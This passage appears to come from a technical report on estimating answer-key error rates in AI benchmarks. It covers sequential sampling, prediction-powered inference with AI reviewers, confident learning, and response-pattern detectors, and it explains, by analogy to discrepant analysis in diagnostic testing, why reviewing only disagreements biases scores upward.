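2. It uses the reviews so far to predict how many labels in each stratum are wrong.
3. It picks the next stratum at random, favouring large strata with uncertain labels, as in Neyman allocation, while leaving every stratum some chance.
4. After the expert's verdict, it corrects the predicted error rate by the difference between the verdict and the prediction, weighted by the record's chance of selection. The corrected figure is unbiased even if the predictions are poor.

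To form the interval, ATLAS tests each possible error rate as if two gamblers were betting against it. One bets that the rate is too low and the other that it is too high. If the rate is correct, the bets are fair, and a gambler in a fair game who can't go into debt has at most a one in 40 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 40. ATLAS excludes a rate from the interval once either gambler does this. Because there are two gamblers, the true rate has at most a 5% chance of being excluded, however long the betting lasts.

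The table gives the median number of reviews needed to estimate the error rate to within 2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence. The last column is for an ordinary normal interval with a sample size fixed in advance.

| Dataset | ATLAS | ATLAS, uniform sampling | Waudby-Smith and Ramdas | Normal interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan wildlife | 603 | 814 | 4,021 | 1,481 |
| CIFAR-10N (small images) | 790 | 980 | 4,035 | 1,434 |
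| ReImageNet (ImageNet relabelled) | 1,394 | 1,539 | 2,216 | 748 |
| CleanCoNLL (names in text) | 281 | 293 | 435 | 119 |

On the first two datasets, ATLAS needs fewer reviews than even the normal interval, because it uses predictions, which the normal interval doesn't. On the other two, it needs about twice as many. The comparison slightly favours the normal interval, since Lin and colleagues calculated its sample size from the true variance, which an auditor wouldn't know.

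An auditor could apply the method to a list of disagreements by counting false failures instead of wrong labels and using confidence bands as strata. For an audit of 120 items, though, fixing the sample size in advance is simpler and probably more precise. ATLAS also assumes that the expert's verdict is correct.

### Combining an AI reviewer with a human sample

An AI reviewer can judge all 500 disagreements cheaply, but its average verdict may be biased. On ImageNet-A, where Guo's annotator judged 10% of the labels wrong, two AI judges judged only 4.0% wrong and missed most of the errors. The risk remains even when an AI judge agrees closely with humans. In Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a kappa of 0.81, which researchers commonly call almost perfect agreement, still led to false findings of a difference between two groups about 37% of the time.

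*Prediction-powered inference* uses the AI verdicts and corrects them with a random human sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it as a general method, and for averages it matches the "difference estimator" from survey sampling. Counting a false failure as 1 and a genuine failure as 0, the estimate is

average AI verdict on all disagreements + average of (human verdict − AI verdict) on the reviewed sample

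Suppose the AI reviewer calls 180 of the 500 disagreements false failures, or 36%. Humans review a simple random sample of 120, with these results:

| | Human: false failure | Human: genuine failure |
|---|---|---|
| AI: false failure | 33 | 10 |
| AI: genuine failure | 5 | 72 |

In the 120 cases both reviewed, the humans found 38 false failures and the AI reviewer found 43, so the average difference is −5/120, or −4.2 points. The corrected estimate is 36% − 4.2 points, or 31.8%. Its standard error depends on how much the differences vary, since the AI verdicts cover the whole list and have no sampling error. The standard error is 2.8 points, which gives an interval of about 26% to 37%. The human verdicts alone would give 31.7%, with a standard error of 3.7 points and an interval of 24% to 39%. Matching the combined estimate's precision with human verdicts alone would take about 178 reviews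 instead of 120.

There is a saving if the AI reviewer and the humans differ on a small enough share of items, roughly less than r(1 − r), where r is the share of disagreements that are false failures. In the example, they differ on 12.5% of items, and r(1 − r) is 22%. If only 5% of the disagreements were false failures, the threshold would be 4.75%, and using an AI reviewer that differed from the humans on 6% of items would make the estimate less precise.

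Giving the AI verdicts less weight protects against this. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) multiplies the AI verdict by a number λ in both parts of the formula. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, and with λ at zero it is simply the human average. In the example, the best value is about 0.7, which lowers the standard error to 2.6 points. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human reviews that such an estimate is worth:

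effective reviews = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

Here N is the number of items with an AI verdict, and ρ is the correlation between the human and AI verdicts. In the example ρ² is 0.52, so the 120 reviews give an effective sample size of about 200. Arawjo's simulations suggest that the method becomes worthwhile at a ρ² of about 0.4, where it increases the effective sample size by about half, and that it brings little benefit below 0.2.

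The correction is valid only if humans review a random sample. If they review only the items on which the AI reviewer is unsure, its error rate on hard items will be applied to easy ones. With a stratified sample, the auditor can make the correction separately in each stratum and weight the results as before. Any adjustments to the AI reviewer's instructions should be made using items outside the sample, since otherwise it will look more accurate on the sample than on the rest of the list. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human verdicts and sets 15 as the minimum.

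Perfect agreement in a small sample needs the same caution as finding no false failures. If the AI reviewer matches the humans on all 30 reviewed items, the calculated standard error is zero, but the upper limit from the rule of three is still disagreement on 10% of the list. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the sample and disclosing that they were added. On one, the AI reviewer wrongly reports a false failure, and on the other, it misses a real one.

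## Confident learning and other label-error detectors as estimators

A *label-error detector* is a program that scores each item in a dataset by how likely its recorded label is to be wrong. It needs no adjudicators and covers the whole benchmark, including the items that a model passes, so an auditor may want to report the number of flagged items as the key-error rate. Most detectors only rank items, but the best-known one, *confident learning*, also estimates the error rate. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) assembled the method from earlier ideas, and *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) calls it a staple of research on wrong labels.

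### The steps of confident learning

Confident learning is meant for datasets in which every item belongs to one of a fixed set of classes, such as types of document. It uses the recorded labels and a classifier's probabilities:

1. Obtain each item's probabilities from a classifier that hasn't trained on that item. One way is to split the items into four parts, train on three, predict the fourth and rotate.
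2. Set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability of that class among the items with that recorded label.
3. Count each item under the class whose probability reaches its threshold, or under the most probable such class if there are several. Leave the item out if no class reaches its threshold.
4. Put the counts in a table with the recorded labels as rows and the apparent classes as columns. Scale each row up to the total number of items with that label.
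5. Divide the table by the number of items. The sum of the entries off the diagonal is the estimated error rate.

The first step matters because a classifier can memorise wrong labels. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 images with human labels, 39.4% of which were wrong. Its predictions disagreed with 39.5% of the labels after two passes through the data, but with only 0.6% after 40 passes.

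As an invented example, take 1,000 office documents labelled as letters, memos or invoices, with thresholds of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.90. One document labelled as a letter has probabilities of 0.20 for letter, 0.75 for memo and 0.05 for invoice. It counts as an apparent memo, because 0.75 is above 0.70. Another has 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05. The classifier's top choice is again memo, but no probability reaches its threshold, so the document isn't counted. The full counts are:

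| Recorded label | Documents | Apparent letter | Apparent memo | Apparent invoice | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 400 | 270 | 24 | 6 | 100 |
| Memo | 350 | 16 | 256 | 8 | 70 |
| Invoice | 250 | 4 | 4 | 192 | 50 |

The first row has 300 counted documents out of 400, so each of its counts is multiplied by 400/300. The other two rows are multiplied by 1.25:

| Recorded label | Letter | Memo | Invoice |
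|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 360 | 32 | 8 |
| Memo | 20 | 320 | 10 |
| Invoice | 5 | 5 | 240 |

The off-diagonal entries add up to 80, which gives an estimated error rate of 8.0%. Before scaling they added up to 62. The other 18 come from assuming that the 220 uncounted documents are mislabelled as often as the counted ones with the same label. That is a strong assumption, because the uncounted documents are the hardest for the classifier.

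Using a separate threshold for each class corrects for a classifier that tends to assign higher probabilities to some classes than to others. If the thresholds were 0.90 for letters and 0.40 for memos, a document with a probability of 0.55 for letter and 0.45 for memo would count as a memo, even though letter has the higher probability.

The auditor can flag the 62 documents counted in the off-diagonal cells, or rank all 1,000 documents by the probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability of any other label and flag the lowest 80.

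### When the estimate is correct

Confident learning assumes that each item has one true class and that mislabelling depends only on that class. Under this assumption, every memo has the same chance of being mislabelled as a letter, however much it looks like one. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang consider this reasonable for many datasets, since a leopard is more likely to be mislabelled as a jaguar than as a bathtub. That example shows that errors depend on the class, but it doesn't rule out that they also depend on other features of the item.

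Under this assumption, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that the method finds exactly the mislabelled items, and gets the table right up to rounding, if three conditions hold:

- Members of a class receive that class's label at a higher rate than members of any other class do.
- No item reaches the thresholds of two classes.
- Each predicted probability is close enough to its ideal value to fall on the same side of the threshold.

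The *ideal* probability of a label is the rate at which items of the same true class receive that label. In the paper's example, an image of a dog is labelled as a fox. "Dog" has an ideal probability of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.8, while "fox" has an ideal probability of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.6. The method gets this image right as long as the classifier gives "dog" at least 0.8 and "fox" less than 0.6.

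The third condition is the hardest to meet. Ideal probabilities would be the same for every dog, but a real classifier is less sure about a dog seen from behind. Li and colleagues made mislabelling depend only on the class by switching 40% of the labels in each class of CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, to a similar class. Confident learning estimated an error rate of 47.4% when the true rate was 39.9%, and only 56% of the labels it flagged were wrong. The classifier probably confused the similar classes with each other, so many of its probabilities fell on the wrong side of the thresholds.

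Real labelling errors also depend on the item. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) found that when language models mislabel items, they tend to choose from a few plausible classes, which vary from item to item. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found a mismatch on CIFAR-10 between the errors that confident learning reports and those that people recognise.

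Near-copies of the same item can also cause confident learning to miss label errors. If a classifier has seen a near-copy with the same wrong label, its prediction isn't really out-of-sample, and it may repeat that label. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* reports that about 10.5% of the benchmark's labels are wrong and that 35.2% of its test documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set.

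### Option letters and free-text keys

In a multiple-choice benchmark the recorded label is a letter from A to D, but the letters aren't classes in the sense that confident learning assumes. Questions with the key A have nothing in common except the position of the recorded answer. Shuffling the options would change the labels and the thresholds, and possibly the estimate, without making any key more or less correct. A fixed rate at which true Cs are recorded as As makes sense only for copying errors, such as the MMLU parsing errors that turned a B into a C, because factual mistakes in a key depend on the question.

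The software will still produce a number from a language model's probabilities for A to D. Each threshold is then roughly the model's average probability for the recorded option, and the method counts the questions on which another option reaches its threshold. These confident disagreements include the model's confident mistakes. Suppose 30 of 1,000 keys are wrong, and the method counts 25 of them along with 40 correct keys. The unscaled estimate is 6.5%, more than double the true 3%.

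One adaptation is to treat each pair of a question and an option as an item and class it as "correct" or "incorrect", which mean the same for every question. The scores are the model's probabilities that each option is correct, as in P(True). If each question has one correct option, a wrong key mislabels both the recorded option and the one that should have been recorded. With 30 wrong keys among 1,000 four-option questions, 60 of 4,000 pairs are mislabelled, or 1.5%. To get the key-error rate, the auditor halves the number of mislabelled pairs and divides by the number of questions, which gives 3%.

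With free-text keys and software tests, every reference answer has the same label, "correct", so there is no second class to compare it with. An auditor could instead apply the method to model outputs, using the recorded marks "pass" and "fail" as labels. The number of outputs marked "fail" that appear correct would then estimate the number of false failures. This setup fits the problem, but the class-only assumption would require the benchmark to reject every correct output with the same probability. That assumption is false here because false failures are concentrated on items with wrong keys or faulty tests.

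These adaptations can still help to rank items for review, but their estimated rates don't have the support of the consistency proof.

### The 2021 study of ten test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. They then paid crowd workers to check every flagged item in eight of the sets, and random samples of 2,500 and 1,000 flagged items in the two largest.

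Five workers judged each item. They saw the recorded label and the detector's suggestion, with examples of both classes, and could choose either label, both or neither. The study counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers chose the recorded label alone. On average across the ten sets, this confirmed 51% of the flags, but the share varied from 15% to 90%. Five of the sets show the range:

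| Test set | Share of items flagged | Flags confirmed | Estimated error rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.0% | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.4% | 26% | 5.85% |
| ImageNet | 10.9% | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 13.5% | 75% | 10.12% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 1.5% | 90% | 1.35% |

The study's best-known result is an average error rate of at least 3.3%; the rate for ImageNet is at least 6%. The average gives each test set equal weight, and QuickDraw raises it considerably, while the median is 2.2%.

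The estimate is "at least" because nobody checked the unflagged items. On ImageNet, confident learning flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 validation images and the workers confirmed 2,916 errors, so the calculation in effect treats the other 44,560 labels as correct. The later relabelling that Guo used put ImageNet's error rate at 11.1%, so the 2021 review probably found at most about half of the wrong labels.

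The two figures are based on different definitions of an error, but correcting for the most obvious difference widens the gap. Guo accepted a label if it fitted any object in the image. The 2,916 errors include 597 images in which most workers saw both the recorded class and the suggested one, and removing these to match Guo's rule lowers the 2021 figure to 4.6%. But the 2021 workers compared only two classes, so some of their verdicts would probably have differed from the later annotators' even on the same image.

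Before any human check, confident learning estimated that 10.9% of ImageNet's labels were wrong. This is close to 11.1%, even though the workers judged nearly half of the flagged labels to be correct, because the number of correct labels it flagged was similar to the number of wrong labels it missed. On CIFAR-100, it flagged 22.4% of the labels and the workers confirmed only about a quarter of those as wrong, so its estimate may well have been much too high.

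If 11.1% of ImageNet's labels are wrong and 2,916 of the wrong labels were flagged, about 5.9% of the unflagged labels are wrong. Reviewing a random sample of just 1,000 unflagged images would have found about 59 of these missed errors.

### Detectors that use response patterns

Other detectors need only a table showing which models passed which questions. If the answer key is wrong on a question, strong models tend to lose the point and weaker ones sometimes gain it, so results on that question correlate negatively with results on the rest of the benchmark. Unlike confident learning, these detectors don't need classes, so they also work for multiple-choice and free-text benchmarks.

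Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, prove that if a model's average score, the common summary of its performance, captures all the information its marks contain about its ability, then success on any one question cannot be negatively correlated with success on any other. They therefore rank questions by their average correlation with the rest. Experts reviewed the 50 questions with the lowest averages in each of nine benchmarks and found up to 84% of them flawed.

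"Flawed" here includes wrong keys, ambiguous questions and grading faults. Because the method uses only the marks, it can detect correct answers that a grader rejected for their format, which checking the keys alone would miss. It can also flag a sound question that tests an unusual skill.

Truong and colleagues tested three versions of the signal on 997 GSM8K questions, 88 of which Vendrow and colleagues had identified as defective. Each version missed some of the 88. The expert review also found 16 defective questions that Vendrow and colleagues had missed, so the reference list was incomplete. The ranking improved with more models and more developers, and Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

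In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) aim for a method that works with fewer models. For each pair of questions, they fit the best non-decreasing curve that predicts results on one from results on the other. They record how much of the variation the curve explains, with a minus sign if models that do better on one question tend to do worse on the other. A question is suspicious if its average across all its pairs is low.

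Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a statistical model from educational testing. The probability that a model matches the key is

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A very weak model matches the key with probability c and a very strong one with probability d. A hard question with a correct key has a high b, but d is still near 1. If the key is wrong, even the strongest models rarely match it, so d is low.

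Land and Bikel fit each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flag it if the second fit is better. They used the results of 114 models on seven benchmarks, and had GPT-5.4 judge the keys after reading other models' arguments for and against them. Of the 200 highest-ranked questions, excluding those GPT-5.4 considered matters of taste, 95% had wrong keys.

Ranking items by how many of the ten strongest AI models contradicted the key was simpler and did nearly as well, at 91.5%. The statistical model also needs many respondents. With all 114 AI models, 98% of the 100 items it ranked highest had wrong keys, but this fell to 85% with 15 AI models and 71% with seven.

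GPT-5.4's judgements are a weak standard, because a strong model may share mistakes with the strong models whose disagreement with the key the detector measures. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking, but the other models could still share its mistakes. The detector can also flag a good question by mistake. If weak models guess and strong ones all choose the same tempting wrong option, the pattern looks the same as a wrong key.

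None of these methods can rank a question that every model passes or every model fails, since the results don't vary. Land and Bikel set aside 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer. The models all matched the key on most of these items, but they all contradicted it on 27, which is in itself a strong reason to review those 27. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes response patterns as a way to screen items before checking their content.

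In Land and Bikel's results, one model trained to rate answers agreed with 78% of the flagged keys on preference questions, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have trained on the benchmark's labels. If so, its probabilities for those items aren't the out-of-sample probabilities that confident learning requires. Anyone who applies confident learning to a language model faces this risk.

### Why a good detector can be a poor estimator

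A detector's *precision* is the share of flagged items whose keys are wrong. Its *recall* is the share of all wrong keys that it flags, which is the capture share if adjudicators review every flag. Li and colleagues give the relation between these and the error rate:

share of items flagged = true error rate × recall / precision

This is Guo's identity rearranged. The share flagged equals the true rate only if recall and precision are equal, and both can be equally bad. Li and colleagues ran confident learning on image datasets for which they had reference labels. The recall in the last column is derived from their other figures:

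| Dataset and source of wrong labels | True rate | Estimate | Precision | Recall (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, human annotators | 8.3% | 5.8% | 92% | 64% |
| CIFAR-10, random changes | 20.3% | 20.5% | 96% | 97% |
| CIFAR-100, random changes | 19.7% | 22.9% | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-100, human annotators | 41.3% | 34.7% | 84% | 70% |
| Food-101N, web searches | 19.2% | 19.8% | 46% | 48% |

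The estimate for Food-101N, a set of food photographs labelled by search query, is off by only 0.6 points. But more than half of the flagged labels were correct, and the method missed more than half of the wrong labels. An auditor who saw only the 19.8% estimate couldn't distinguish this result from the one for CIFAR-10 with randomly changed labels, where the method found almost all the errors.

Confident learning also flagged 4.6% of the original CIFAR-100 labels, which Li and colleagues treat as entirely correct. Some of the flagged labels may be wrong, since the 2021 study found errors in at least 5.85% of CIFAR-100's test labels.

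High precision doesn't make the share flagged a good estimate of the error rate either. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, replaced the wrong options in multiple-choice questions with city names and flagged questions that three small models still got wrong. On 373 MMLU questions that experts had already checked, the method flagged two, and both were flawed. But the experts had found nine flawed questions, so recall was 22%. The share flagged was 0.5%, while the true rate was 2.4%.

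Recall is low because a wrong but plausible key still looks better than a list of cities, so the test mostly catches keys that make no sense. Adding flags from a language model that judged the wording raised recall to 44% but lowered precision to 36%. The combination flagged 11 questions, or 2.9%, which is again close to the true rate, although seven of the 11 flags were wrong. With only nine flawed questions, these figures are very rough, and the Wilson interval for the 22% recall runs from 6% to 55%.

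Precision among the top-ranked items is even less informative about the error rate, because the auditor chooses how many items to review. If 84% of the top 50 questions are flawed, the benchmark has at least 42 flawed questions. That is 17% of a 252-question benchmark, the size of one of the medical sets that Truong and colleagues reviewed, but 0.7% of their largest benchmark, which has 5,693 questions.

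Hardy and colleagues judge detectors by the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen bad item ranks above a randomly chosen good one. This measures how much reviewing time a ranking can save. It gives no information about the error rate, because a detector could have the same AUC whether 1% or 20% of a benchmark's items are bad.

Land and Bikel's results show that a precise detector can still miss many errors. The detector flagged 874 of 19,164 items, and GPT-5.4 judged 81% of these, or about 708, to be wrong or a matter of taste. Only 3% of the 18,290 unflagged items were defective in this sense, but that adds about 550 more. In total, about 6.6% of the items were defective, compared with 4.6% flagged, and the detector caught only about 56% of the defective items.

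### Turning a detector into an estimator

An auditor can turn any detector into an estimator by reviewing a random sample from every range of its scores, including the lowest, and weighting the results as in the stratified estimate. The detector's scores then only define the strata, so a poor detector doesn't bias the estimate.

Suppose a detector flags 200 of 5,000 items. Adjudicators review 100 flagged items and find 80 wrong keys, then review 200 of the 4,800 unflagged items and find four. Each reviewed item in the flagged group stands for two items, and each one in the unflagged group stands for 24:

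- Flagged: 80 × 2 = 160 wrong keys
- Unflagged: 4 × 24 = 96 wrong keys

The estimated key-error rate is 256 / 5,000, or 5.1%, with an interval of about 4% to 8% built from the Wilson limits of the two strata. Reporting the share flagged would have given 4.0%, and counting only the estimated errors among the flags would have given 3.2%. The detector still helps, because a simple random sample would need about 500 reviews instead of 300 to reach the same standard error.

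Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged items, where the four errors found are scaled up to an estimated 96. Neyman allocation would therefore assign only about 32 of the 300 reviews to the flagged group.

*Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026) reports a weighted audit of 200 questions from a benchmark of 12,000. A keyword search for negatively worded questions had flagged 101 of the 200, and these 101 represent 3,118 questions in the benchmark. According to one of the two sets of review records, 91% of the flagged questions by weight were negatively worded. According to the other set, 6.3% of questions by weight had an additional defensible answer, and another 8.0% were unresolved. If all the unresolved questions also had an additional answer, the share would be 14.3%.

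To estimate the false-failure share instead, the auditor applies the same design only to the marked failures, using the detector's scores in place of the model's confidence.

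## Mistakes by the adjudicators and the upward bias of one-sided review

The estimates so far mostly treat an adjudicator's verdict as the truth, but adjudicators make mistakes. In a review of disagreements, those mistakes can raise the score but never lower it, because the reviewers can only change failures to passes. Medical statisticians argued about the same design in the 1990s, and most of what they worked out applies to benchmarks.

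### Discrepant analysis in medical testing

A laboratory wants to measure the sensitivity of a new infection test (here, the share of infected people who test positive) and its specificity (the share of uninfected people who test negative). Often it can only compare the new test with an older reference test that is also sometimes wrong. In *discrepant analysis*, the laboratory runs both tests on every specimen and a third test only where the two disagree. If the third test agrees with the new one, the laboratory changes the reference result to match. The new test corresponds to the model, the reference test to the answer key, and the third test to the adjudicator.

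Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, work through an example with data that Wu and colleagues collected on chlamydia, a bacterial infection. The new test was an immunoassay, the reference was cell culture, and the third test was PCR, which detects the bacterium's DNA:

| Immunoassay | Culture | Specimens | Positive by PCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 20 | not needed |
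| Positive | Negative | 7 | 4 |
| Negative | Positive | 3 | 2 |
| Negative | Negative | 294 | 2 |

Measured against culture alone, the immunoassay's sensitivity is 20/23, or 87.0%. Discrepant analysis uses only the PCR results in the two middle rows, which raises sensitivity to 24/26, or 92.3%, and specificity from 97.7% to 99.0%. But PCR also found two infections among the 294 specimens that both other tests called negative. Counting those two lowers sensitivity to 24/28, or 85.7%, which is below the original figure, so the apparent improvement in sensitivity came from excluding PCR results for specimens on which the two tests agreed.

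Laboratories had been using discrepant analysis since at least 1984. Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, objected that its estimates are too high even if the third test is perfect. Miller reached the same conclusion algebraically. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, calculated the size of the bias and found that it is usually positive.

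Defenders of discrepant analysis pointed out that using culture alone as the reference is biased too. If culture misses infections that a better test finds, the comparison makes the better test look worse than it is. Green and colleagues compared the two biases for DNA-based chlamydia tests in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*. They concluded that discrepant analysis has only a small bias in specificity, generally smaller than the bias from using culture alone. Their defence only partly covers sensitivity, where the result depends critically on whether culture ever gives a false positive.

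Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) partly agreed with both sides in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*. The resolved figures are always higher than the original ones, but either set can be closer to the truth.

In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US Food and Drug Administration tells manufacturers not to estimate a test's performance from results that were changed by reviewing only the disagreements. The agency knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the disagreements alone, and requires a perfect third test on at least some of the agreements as well.

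The agency's example has 220 people. The new test and the reference agree on 211 of them (95.9%). The new test is judged right in eight of the nine discrepancies, which raises the figure to 219 (99.5%). But both tests were wrong for seven of the people they agreed on, so the new test was right for only 212 (96.4%). Resolving the discrepancies therefore replaced an estimate about half a percentage point too low with one about three points too high.

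Researchers still use the method. *Development and Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Test in a Low-Resource Setting*, which evaluated a rapid chlamydia test in Fiji, did no further testing when the first two results agreed. A systematic review, *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)*, warns that published estimates for such tests may be too high for this reason.

### Why the score can't fall

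The figures can improve even if the third test provides no information; the FDA notes that a coin flip would be enough. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 specimens. The new test and the reference test are both positive on 80 and both negative on 880, and they disagree on 40, 20 in each direction. The new test's apparent sensitivity is 80/100, or 80%, and its apparent specificity is 880/900, or 97.8%. The laboratory then flips a coin to settle each disagreement. On average, the flips "confirm" ten of the new test's 20 extra positives and ten of its 20 extra negatives. Its apparent sensitivity rises to 90/100, or 90%, and its apparent specificity to 890/900, or 98.9%.

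The proof for a benchmark takes only a few lines:

1. A model passes N − D of N items, so its recorded score is (N − D) / N.
2. Adjudicators review some or all of the D marked failures and accept G of them as correct. Nobody reviews the passes, so their marks stay the same.
3. The new score is (N − D + G) / N. Since G can't be negative, the new score is at least as high as the old one.

The proof doesn't depend on how the adjudicators decide. In the running example, an adjudicator who flipped a coin would accept about 250 of the 500 disagreements and raise the score from 90% to 95%. One who accepted everything would raise it to 100%. Deleting the G items instead of changing their marks gives (N − D) / (N − G), which can't be lower than the recorded score either. Only a new run of the model on repaired items could lower the score, because the model might then fail items it had passed.

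A higher score after such a review is therefore evidence of a faulty answer key only if the adjudicators accepted more outputs than they would have accepted by mistake alone.

The bias also favours the reviewed model over others. Suppose models A and B both score 90% on the running benchmark, and the auditor reviews only A's 500 disagreements. On these items, B matched the key on 300, agreed with A on 100 and gave a third answer on 100. If a coin flip decides whether to replace the key with A's answer on each item, then on average A gains 250 marks and rises to 95%, while B loses 150, gains 50 and falls to 88%. An auditor who wants to compare models should review the disagreements of all of them, under the same rules.

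### Whether the corrected score is too high

A review that can only raise the score doesn't necessarily raise it above the truth. The recorded score may have been too low, and careless adjudicators can also miss false failures. With F false failures and S shared errors, as before, the two scores differ from the true accuracy by

- recorded score − true accuracy = (S − F) / N
- corrected score − true accuracy = (S + wrongly accepted outputs − missed false failures) / N

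If the adjudicators make no mistakes, the corrected score is too high by S / N, so it is exactly right when there are no shared errors and never too low. If they do make mistakes, the score is too low only when the false failures they miss outnumber the shared errors and the wrong outputs they accept combined.

Under these equations, a correction by perfect adjudicators moves the score further from the truth whenever S is more than half of F. In the running example, 79 shared errors are enough, or 1.8% of the 4,500 agreements. In the FDA's example, the new test had eight false failures and seven shared errors, so the correction made the estimate worse.

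This settles much of the argument between Hadgu and Green. Hadgu was right that the method pushes the figures upward, and Green was right that the starting figures can be too low by more than the method overshoots. Which effect is larger depends on the agreements, so finding out requires a sample of them rather than more work on the disagreements.

### Correcting for known error rates

The share of false failures among the disagreements doesn't depend on the agreements, but it does depend on the adjudicators. Let a be their sensitivity (how often they accept a correct output) and b their specificity (how often they reject a wrong one). If the true false-failure share is r, the share they will report on average is

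q = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − b)

The first part is the false failures they recognise, and the second is the genuine failures they accept by mistake. Solving for r gives

r = (q + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the *Rogan–Gladen estimator* and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

If the adjudicators in the running example have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the reported 31.5% becomes (0.315 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8, or 26.9%. The estimated number of false failures falls from 157.5 to about 134. The adjudicators would miss about 13 of these and wrongly accept about 37 of the other 366 outputs. When the two error rates are equal, wrong acceptances outnumber misses if fewer than half of the disagreements are false failures.

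The correction raises the estimated share of false failures from 70% to 75% among the confident disagreements and lowers it from 15% to 6% among the low-confidence ones. More than half of the false failures reported in the low-confidence group would then be the adjudicators' own mistakes, which matters to anyone who plans to rewrite those keys.

The result depends strongly on the specificity. With the sensitivity held at 90%, the result is 22.0% at a specificity of 85% and 31.2% at a specificity of 95%. If the reported share is smaller than 1 − b, the formula gives a negative number. Wrong acceptances alone could then explain all the reported false failures, and the auditor can't show that any false failures exist.

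#### The wider interval

Dividing by a + b − 1 also magnifies the sampling error. In the running example, the standard error of the reported share was 3.3 points. That figure applies to estimating what the same adjudicators would report on all 500 items. When estimating the true share, their random mistakes raise it to about 3.5 points. Dividing this by 0.8 gives 4.4 points, so the interval is 18% to 36% even if the error rates are known exactly, compared with 25% to 38% before the correction.

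In practice, the auditor has to estimate a and b as well. For small errors, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

(variance of q + r² × variance of a + (1 − r)² × variance of b) / (a + b − 1)²

Suppose the auditor tested the adjudicators on 40 correct outputs and 40 wrong ones, and they judged 36 of each correctly. The variance of each error rate is 0.9 × 0.1 / 40, or 0.00225. The standard error of the corrected share rises to 6.4 points, and the interval becomes 14% to 39%. With 200 test outputs of each kind, the interval would be 17% to 36%.

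Uncertainty about the adjudicators' specificity matters about seven times as much here as uncertainty about their sensitivity, because (1 − r)² is about seven times r². An auditor who expects most disagreements to be genuine failures should therefore test the adjudicators mainly on wrong outputs.

Guo reports a real case from ImageNet-Hard, which includes sketches and other pictures from outside ImageNet. No relabelling exists for these pictures, so an annotator labelled 200 of them without seeing any model outputs. The annotator could decide on 143 and found wrong labels on 41% of them (95% interval 33% to 48%). But on control images with known labels, the same annotator had missed four of 14 wrong labels. Dividing 41% by 10/14, the share of wrong labels caught, gives 57%, with an interval of 40% to 90%. The correction more than triples the width of the interval, mainly because it is based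 on 14 control images.

That interval assumes there were no false alarms, because the annotator flagged none of the correctly labelled controls. With so few controls, a false-alarm rate of 10% would be hard to rule out, and it would lower the estimate from 57% to about 50%.

The formula also assumes that the adjudicators err as often on the real disagreements as on the test items. The FDA's draft *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2003) warns that all such adjustments rest on assumptions that somebody has to verify. One common assumption is that two tests make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful if they measure the same thing. Adjudicators and models can likewise choose the same tempting wrong answer. Alonzo and Pepe are particularly concerned about the equivalent case in diagnostic testing, in which the third test errs in the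 same way as the new one.

### Anchoring, blinding and control items

An adjudicator who first reads the model's answer with a fluent explanation may accept it because nothing looks wrong. Psychologists call this influence of the first answer *anchoring*. It can also favor the recorded answer, if the adjudicator sees that one first and assumes the question's author checked it.

Suppose anchoring makes adjudicators accept 20% of the wrong outputs instead of 10%, and 95% of the correct ones instead of 90%. In the running example, a true share of 26.9% would then appear as 40.2%. If the auditor had measured the adjudicators' accuracy on outputs without explanations, and still used 90% for both correct and wrong outputs, the corrected estimate would be 37.7%, almost 11 percentage points too high.

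Blinding is the standard protection. A teaching checklist, UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, asks whether the people who determined the patients' true condition knew the result of the test under evaluation. The researchers in Fiji masked the initial results when they ran the third test. For a benchmark, a blind review could have three stages:

1. The adjudicator answers the question alone, or at least writes down what a correct answer must satisfy.
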